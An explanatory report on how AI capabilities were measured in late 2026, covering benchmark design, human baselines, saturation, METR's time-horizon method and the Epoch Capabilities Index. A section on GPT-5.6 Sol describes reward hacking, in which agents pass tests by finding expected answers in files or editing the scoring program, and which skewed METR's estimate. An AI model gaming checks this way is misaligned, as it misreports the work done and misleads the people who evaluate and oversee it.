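# The state of AI capabilities in late 2026 and how to judge where they are heading

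## What it means to measure AI against people

The capability of an AI system means which tasks it can complete, how often it succeeds and at what cost. Researchers have compared machines with people since the field began, partly because human ability is the one standard every reader already knows. The general-purpose systems of 2026 write software, prove theorems and operate computers, and they outscore human test-takers on many tests. It is harder to judge whether they are better than people at the skill being tested, mostly because the answer depends on how testers set up the comparison.

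### Models and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, released or not. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Developers set those values in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the values to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The network learns things like grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they improve its predictions.

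The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming assignments many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like those that scored well more probable. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research in both stages, along with work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning works most easily on tasks that a computer can score with little computation, which explains a good deal about where AI is strong.

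A model alone only produces output. An agent is a model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own. The software, tools and instructions around the model are its scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the goal, and the model writes a command, such as to open a file or run tests. The scaffold then carries out the command and returns the result, and this repeats until the work is done or the budget runs out. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are scaffolds for programming. Because an agent includes both a model and a scaffold, careful testers name both when they report a score. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports coding index scores of 67 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

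### The leading models in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the leading public models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked them first and second on November 17, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The order depends on the test. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download, trail by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had on December 3 a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Some models are available only to selected customers. Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in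 AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154*, describes Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 as Fable 5.1 with looser restraints, for vetted organizations. The laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so every public ranking understates what exists.

### Where a test score comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its result depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model.

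An invented benchmark has ten bookkeeping tasks, and in each one an agent must turn a month of receipts into a correct ledger. The agent always succeeds on four tasks and succeeds half the time on another four. It always fails the last two because their receipts are scans and the scaffold has no tool for reading them. With one attempt per task and credit only for a perfect ledger, the expected score is (4 + 4 × ½ + 0) ÷ 10, or 60%. In the table, one condition changes at a time and the model stays the same.

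| Change to the test | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Tasks: two more ledgers with scans replace two that the agent always gets right | 40% |
| Scaffold: a tool for reading scans makes those two tasks reliable | 80% |
| Attempts: a task counts if any of three tries succeeds | 75% |
| Attempts: a task counts only if all three tries succeed | 45% |
| Spending limit: $5 per task, when two of the reliable tasks need $8 | 40% |
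| Scoring rule: half credit for failures on the four uncertain tasks | 70% |

If a human bookkeeper gets 65%, the same model is either well below human level or comfortably above it, depending on the row, and every row is accurate.

Scores on real tests shift by similar amounts. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software. Switching the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The setup matters less on simple question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on a test this small.

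The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* cites an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, that completed over 60% of the tasks in the τ-bench test on a single run. When the agent had to succeed on all eight runs of the same task, its pass rate fell below 25%. A person deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs the lower figure. Someone who can check the answers and discard the bad ones may care more about the best of several tries.

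Results also depend on how much the tester is willing to spend. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task for the top-ranked model at its highest setting. The median time for comparable models is about 13 minutes. A tester who capped spending at $10 per task would be measuring something else. The computer that the agent works on also affects results. Engineers at Anthropic found that a strict memory limit could stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and they then repeated one agent benchmark under six resource allocations.

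No setup is neutral. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models with one another, and the best available product to find out what AI can do at all. A single score is rarely enough to answer both questions.

### What "human level" can mean

A human baseline is a measure of how well specified people perform the same tasks as the AI under stated conditions. The choice of people and conditions matters a great deal. The people might be a cross-section of the public, typical professionals, the best expert alive or a team of experts. They might work with or without a search engine, for ten minutes or a week.

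Epoch AI faced nearly all of these choices in 2025, when it wanted a human baseline for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes how around forty strong mathematicians and undergraduates met at MIT in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time, solved about 22%. The model therefore beat the average team, but the humans scored 35%, well ahead of the model, if a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it.

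Neither figure is quite fair. The average is too low because no team had an expert in every subject, and the pooled score gives humans eight attempts at each problem to the model's one. Epoch AI also tried to correct for the competition's unusual mix of difficulty, which raised the human range to between 30% and 52%. But the same correction would have given o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, where it actually scored 19%, so Epoch AI distrusted the method. A later Epoch AI audit, reported by Digital Applied (2026), found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems.

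Time limits cause similar mismatches. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) used the official scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics to compare an AI with the mean of all contestants and the mean of the gold medalists, who are roughly the top twelfth. The contestants had five hours for three problems, while the AI gave one response per run. It is debatable which side this difference favors.

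An average can also hide how consistently an AI performs. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a set of programming problems with no perfect answer, o4-mini's rating placed it in the top 11.8% of human competitors. It produced outstanding results on 5% of problems, compared with 4% for people with that rating, but reached a solid standard on only 32.5%, compared with 56.2% for those people.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace "human level" with a scale based on the whole world's population. They give a question the difficulty level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is a base estimated for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. No one has tested the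 world's population, so the researchers estimate p by using a language model to adjust real exam results for age, schooling, language and other factors. The adjustments worked well where the researchers could check them against known groups, but those groups are not a global sample.

A more modest remedy is to report who took the test, though many benchmarks have no human results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between their conditions and the AI's.

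### When a test stops measuring

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. This differs from reaching human level, since models can pass the human score and still spread out above it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are far apart. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

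The "nearly half" figure depends on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, which is meant to keep very large tests from dominating. Suppose the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a 400-question test. The index treats it as a 20-question test and gives about 0.95, which is very high saturation. Using all 400 questions would give about 0.38, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of saturated benchmarks.

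Benchmarks saturate quickly. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, every model solved under 2% of its problems; OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 98% of the hardest tier. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it. A test loses precision well before it saturates. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale. In this toy version, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test locates a model to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4.

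High scores can also come from contamination, the leaking of test questions or their answers into training data. A contaminated model may recall a solution instead of working it out. Agents with web access can also find a page that reproduces the problem during the test. The usual defense is to keep the questions private, and Artificial Analysis has given private test sets more weight. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less prone to saturation than public ones. This is probably compatible with privacy guarding against memorized answers, because models can still saturate a private benchmark by getting better at the task. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

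### Whether it measures the right thing

A precise score can still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. Exams for people rest on assumptions about people, such as that anyone who can solve the hard problem can also do the long multiplication, and these may not hold for models.

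Verifiable tasks, such as writing code with tests or a formal proof, are the easiest to test well because someone can check the result quickly and objectively. With judgment tasks, such as writing a business strategy or a research plan, it takes an experienced person or the passage of time to tell whether the result was good. Plenty of work combines the two. For example, AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis benchmark that imitates multi-week office projects, grades verifiable success, quality of analysis and quality of presentation. Verifiable tasks are also well suited to reinforcement learning, so AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to score, which are also the tasks that make good benchmarks. A record built mostly from benchmarks will therefore tend to overstate how well AI performs across all work.

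AI systems are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder, a profile many writers call "jagged." GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' tests of 3D design and robotics planning, but it made no progress over its predecessor on the coding index, and it guessed on 59% of factual questions beyond its knowledge. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that the predecessor set a record in mathematics while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Descriptions of this profile go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists areas where people keep the advantage. It reasonably includes household chores, which robots still do badly, but its figures for GAIA, a test of AI assistants, date from the test's release in 2023.

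### Four kinds of evidence

Test scores are the most common evidence about AI progress and the easiest to compare over time. They include time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can finish would take a person.

Results from real use are closer to what most people want to know than test scores are, and the two can differ sharply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index. Such evidence is slow to gather and usually comes from one workplace with its own habits, so it generalizes less well than its realism suggests.

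The inputs to AI are money, electricity, researchers, and above all compute, which is the amount of computation developers use to train or run a model. Chip orders and construction sites are visible a year or more before the models they will produce, so inputs are useful for forecasting. They show how much effort the industry is making, but not how much ability each additional dollar buys.

Forecasts combine the other evidence with someone's judgment, and they deserve about as much trust as the forecaster's record justifies. After the MIT competition, Epoch AI's author guessed that the true human baseline on FrontierMath was between 30% and 50% and that AI would clearly pass it by the end of 2025. Digital Applied reports that by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was solving about 88% of the problems in the hardest tier of a corrected edition of the test.

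## METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can finish

A benchmark score gives outsiders little idea of what an AI agent can do, and the same score on two benchmarks may reflect very different abilities. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reports ability in hours instead. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so METR expects an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. Anyone can picture two hours of work. This helps explain why METR's chart of horizons became famous, and probably also why people often misread it.

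### Timing people, then fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems; HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks; and a set of 66 new, shorter tasks. The easiest tasks involve looking up a fact, while harder ones include writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores every result.

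The people METR times are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Around four people attempt a typical task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

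The agent then attempts each task six times, with a limit on how long it may run and how much it may write. METR's staff check the runs for cheating and for signs that the agent ran out of budget. After that they fit a curve that predicts success from the human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the odds are even. A more able agent has a higher α. The slope β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Logistic regression finds the α and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of puzzle doesn't dominate the result.

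Suppose an invented agent has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The 50% horizon is the point where the log-odds reach zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2 ÷ 0.6 = 7, and t is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Success at other lengths follows from the same formula:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

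The 80% horizon requires odds of success of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds only 0.6 to the log-odds, so the length has to halve 2.3 times to reach 80%. That gives a horizon of 26 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The gap is this large because the agent's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, so even a modest gain in reliability requires much shorter tasks. With a steeper curve, the two horizons would be closer together.

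Real agents are much like this invented one. METR originally estimated the horizon of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists these figures alongside those of rival models. At 99% reliability, the invented agent's horizon is 38 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the estimate.

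The logistic curve isn't derived from any theory of neural networks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats it as a convenient description that doesn't explain how an agent's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. The researchers also tried exponential decay, in which each extra minute a task takes a human cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons, but their 80% horizons can still differ. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, so the invented agent's would be 41 minutes instead of 26.

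An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent only on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which kind of task comes up, and a user who learns which kinds the agent handles can do considerably better than even odds.

### From a seven-month doubling to a three-month one

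Kwa, West and colleagues plotted models' time horizons against their release dates. From 2019 to early 2025, the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in spring 2025, had a horizon of roughly one hour.

By January 2026 agents were succeeding on much of the task suite, and METR replaced it. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. These long tasks matter most for telling the strongest models apart, but they had the weakest human evidence. Only five of the 31 had times from people who had done them, and the other 26 relied on estimates.

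The new suite made progress look faster. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward dropped from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The models themselves had not changed, so the measured rate of progress depends on which tasks METR picks.

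A doubling time of d days means that horizons grow by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

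Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a year. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which means the time horizon grows by a factor of between 4.8 and 10.6 a year. The 89-day figure deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a shorter period with fewer models, and METR published it without an interval.

Even the enlarged suite was adequate for only a few months. In February METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The method needs tasks on both sides of an agent's limit. When an agent solves some of the hardest tasks available, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50%, and the upper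 end of the interval rises sharply. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

In March METR also corrected a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps estimates away from extreme values. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

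### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs that broke the rules

An agent can pass an automated test without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or editing the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score.

For years, it mattered little how METR scored runs in which a model broke the rules. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision affected the estimate more than anything else. The 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The larger figure is nearly 25 times the smaller, a difference equal to more than sixteen months of progress even if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

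The formula can produce such a jump quite easily. With the invented agent's slope of 0.6, a horizon of 11 hours corresponds to 42% success on sixteen-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours to 92%. Reclassifying half the runs at that length would be roughly enough to move the estimate from 11 hours to 270. The longest tasks in the suite took about 30 hours, so the 270-hour figure is pure extrapolation from a curve fitted to data with almost no failures to limit the estimate.

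Counting a hacked run as a failure understates the ability of an agent that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. If that happened often, 11 hours is too low. Dropping hacked runs could inflate the result, because an agent may cheat most on the tasks it cannot do. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. The 11-hour figure is the much better guide to how much real work the model can complete, though it may be somewhat low. This case also shows that a horizon now depends on the model's conduct as well as its skill, since an equally able model that followed the rules would have scored higher.

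### The update of November 20, 2026

METR repaired its task suite in the autumn. It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure".

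On the new chart, recent models including GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week (some 40 hours), and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from the technology publication The Information. Forty hours is well past the point where METR had called its old measurements unreliable, so the estimate depends heavily on the new long tasks and on METR's judgment of how long they would take people. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive because each week-long task needs several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail.

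The 3.6-month doubling time is slower than the 89 days that METR reported in January for models since 2024. This is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks are different and January's figure was uncertain. The 3.6-month figure also falls inside the interval METR gave in January for the longer period since 2023. Horizons have probably been growing roughly tenfold a year, though that estimate is very uncertain. If that rate continued, the leading models would reach about ten work weeks by late 2027, compared with a little over three at the old seven-month doubling time.

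METR also wanted to know whether the gains carry over to judgment tasks such as choosing a research direction, which can't be scored quickly for reinforcement learning. A laboratory that wanted to hand over its research to AI would need it to do both these tasks and the ones that can be scored quickly.

In one exercise, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is the work its own researchers do. Those researchers scored the results and considered none of the evaluations useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task is a fair stand-in for a common part of research, including in computer science: judging without an answer key whether an argument is sound or merely sounds good.

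The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Even so, none of the designs was found useful, most likely because a design can meet a minimum standard without being something a busy specialist would want to run. Two ratings a year apart are not enough to show a trend, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

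Unlike the results in the original chart, scores on judgment tasks depend on the taste of the people scoring them, and METR's staff are a small group with firm ideas about what a good evaluation looks like. Automated scoring avoids that problem but excludes most of what is interesting about research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for doubting claims of rapid AI transformation, welcomed the more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that the models' shortfall on open-ended work did not surprise him. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap, which could close in a couple of years, as earlier gaps have, or persist because open-ended work offers so little that the main training method can use.

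### Errors in the human times

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes humans, so any errors in those times carry over to its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November, tests how much this matters. METR's standard analysis treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead let the lengths vary to account for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that no one had completed, then recalculated the results.

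The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase is expected because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up or got the task wrong would presumably have needed longer.

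The trend is more reliable than the individual points. If every human time is half as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and correcting the error moves all the points on a logarithmic chart up by the same distance without changing the slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one possible source of such an error, that stronger people took the harder tasks, but METR's public data is not enough to settle whether they did. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical contractor's would be, and horizons measured against one constant person would be growing faster than the chart shows.

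METR (2026) had already examined a related problem, random noise in the human times, in a March research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. It estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%, and might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Noise blurs the link between task length and difficulty, so the fitted curve is flatter than it should be. A flatter curve makes the 80% horizon too short and, for models near the top of the suite, makes the 50% horizon too long.

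One correction lowers the 50% horizons by about a third and another raises them by about as much, so applying only one would be worse than applying neither. When the published horizon is 40 hours, the true value could reasonably be 20 or 80, and a 20% lead by one model over another means little.

### Whether longer always means harder

The standard formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average.

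Their fuller version gives every task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here f is the spline. The family effect captures what similar tasks have in common, and the task effect captures what makes a single task unusually easy or hard for its length. An agent's odds of success depend on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The researchers also accounted for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent, the standard formula would predict that about 60% of the sets of runs on a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so a sixth attempt at the same task adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

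The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder than one that takes three minutes. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both span the same distance on METR's chart. To check that they were not fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the missing results. Their statistical models had better point estimates than the best standard version on all twelve measures.

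This changes the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

They also plotted the models' fitted abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general software ability that is labelled in units of time. On that reading, each doubling is a fairly constant step in ability, and one should take the hours less literally.

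The November update, which came out after that analysis, calls for caution because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond a day. If day-long and week-long tasks were about equally hard for agents, a small gain in ability would make horizons jump from a day to a week. If difficulty rose steeply over that range instead, horizons would stall while models kept improving. The doubling time alone would not reveal either pattern, so METR needs to publish how difficulty changes with task length along with the trend.

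### The S-curve argument

Exponential growth eventually ends, and many technologies have followed an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Critics argue that the points on METR's chart may lie on the lower half of such a curve. In a February 2026 analysis that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss argued more broadly that METR's data cannot distinguish between different trajectories.

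This is right about the fit when the curve's ceiling is distant. Suppose two S-curves start at a horizon of one hour, with an initial doubling time of about four months. One levels off at 40 hours and the other at 4,000. After a year they reach 6.8 and 8.0 hours. No one could detect that difference when METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from under 3 hours to over 12. After two years they reach 25 and 63 hours. They become impossible to confuse only in the third year, when they reach 37 and 454 hours.

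METR gives this same fact as its reason for not fitting an S-curve. With data from only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. In the 2025 paper, an exponential also fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a fixed date.

Later data have counted against the more specific versions of the argument. On an S-curve of this kind, growth slows noticeably as the horizon nears half its ceiling. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in spring 2025 had been the halfway point, the ceiling would have been two hours. GPT-5 passed that within months, at over three and a half hours on the January suite, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five before the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week, which rules out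 any ceiling below 40 hours. If the curve had been near its midpoint in November, the doubling time should have been roughly twice its earlier value, but it was about half of the original seven months.

None of this rules out a ceiling at 1,000 hours or a slowdown next year, but a forecaster who expects either needs a reason other than the shape of the past curve. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January update, gives one. It attributes the recent fast growth to laboratories rapidly increasing the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning, a share that cannot keep multiplying once it is large. The essay expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. As of November, growth had not clearly slowed, but the prediction also covers 2027.

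### What a horizon of N hours does not mean

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent works on it. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they can write code in one go and need to look up less. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. METR has in mind tasks more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only in light of the previous ones.

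The hours also come from contractors who start each task with as little context as a new hire or freelancer would have. Someone who has worked with the same code for three years might finish in a fraction of the time, and much of what makes that person valuable never appears in a written task description. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in their normal work.

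METR measures the horizon on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a good measure of how hard it is for AI. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed only weakly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

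Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, a point Nathan Witkin emphasizes in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The original paper rated its tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that clean tests leave out, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. His objection is fair, but the 30% ceiling applies to models from early 2025 and may no longer hold in December 2026. It is harder to dismiss METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests, and the judgment tasks in the November update support it.

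*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that then decided the leading models' scores, and that most were security puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Laboratories train heavily on both for commercial reasons unrelated to METR, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably even if the model had improved little at other work. Larger task suites have since reduced the problem of small numbers, but what METR tests still overlaps with what laboratories train for.

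A 40-hour horizon does not mean that AI can take over any job with a 40-hour week. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and few employers would accept a 50% chance of failure on each week's work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have taken the chart as proof that human-level AI is close and that others have read it as a sign of approaching catastrophe, although METR measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. This distinction matters because the measure has influenced forecasts such as AI 2027. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons far exceed what OpenAI and Google record on their own staff's work.

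## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale

METR's measurements in hours come from one organization's set of tasks. Most other evidence about AI comes as percentages on benchmarks, which are hard to combine into a long record because each benchmark is informative for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the score. A test that is hard enough for current models can't distinguish among much older ones. GPT-3 and every other model of its time would have scored about zero on FrontierMath.

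The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts benchmarks on one scale by using models that have been tested on more than one of them. If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is. Models tested on only one of the two can then be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory. Educational testers developed that theory to compare students who had taken different exams.

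### Capability, difficulty and slope

Each model gets one number for capability, much as a chess player has a rating, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty. A benchmark also has a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines the three in one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. METR fits the same S-shaped curve, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

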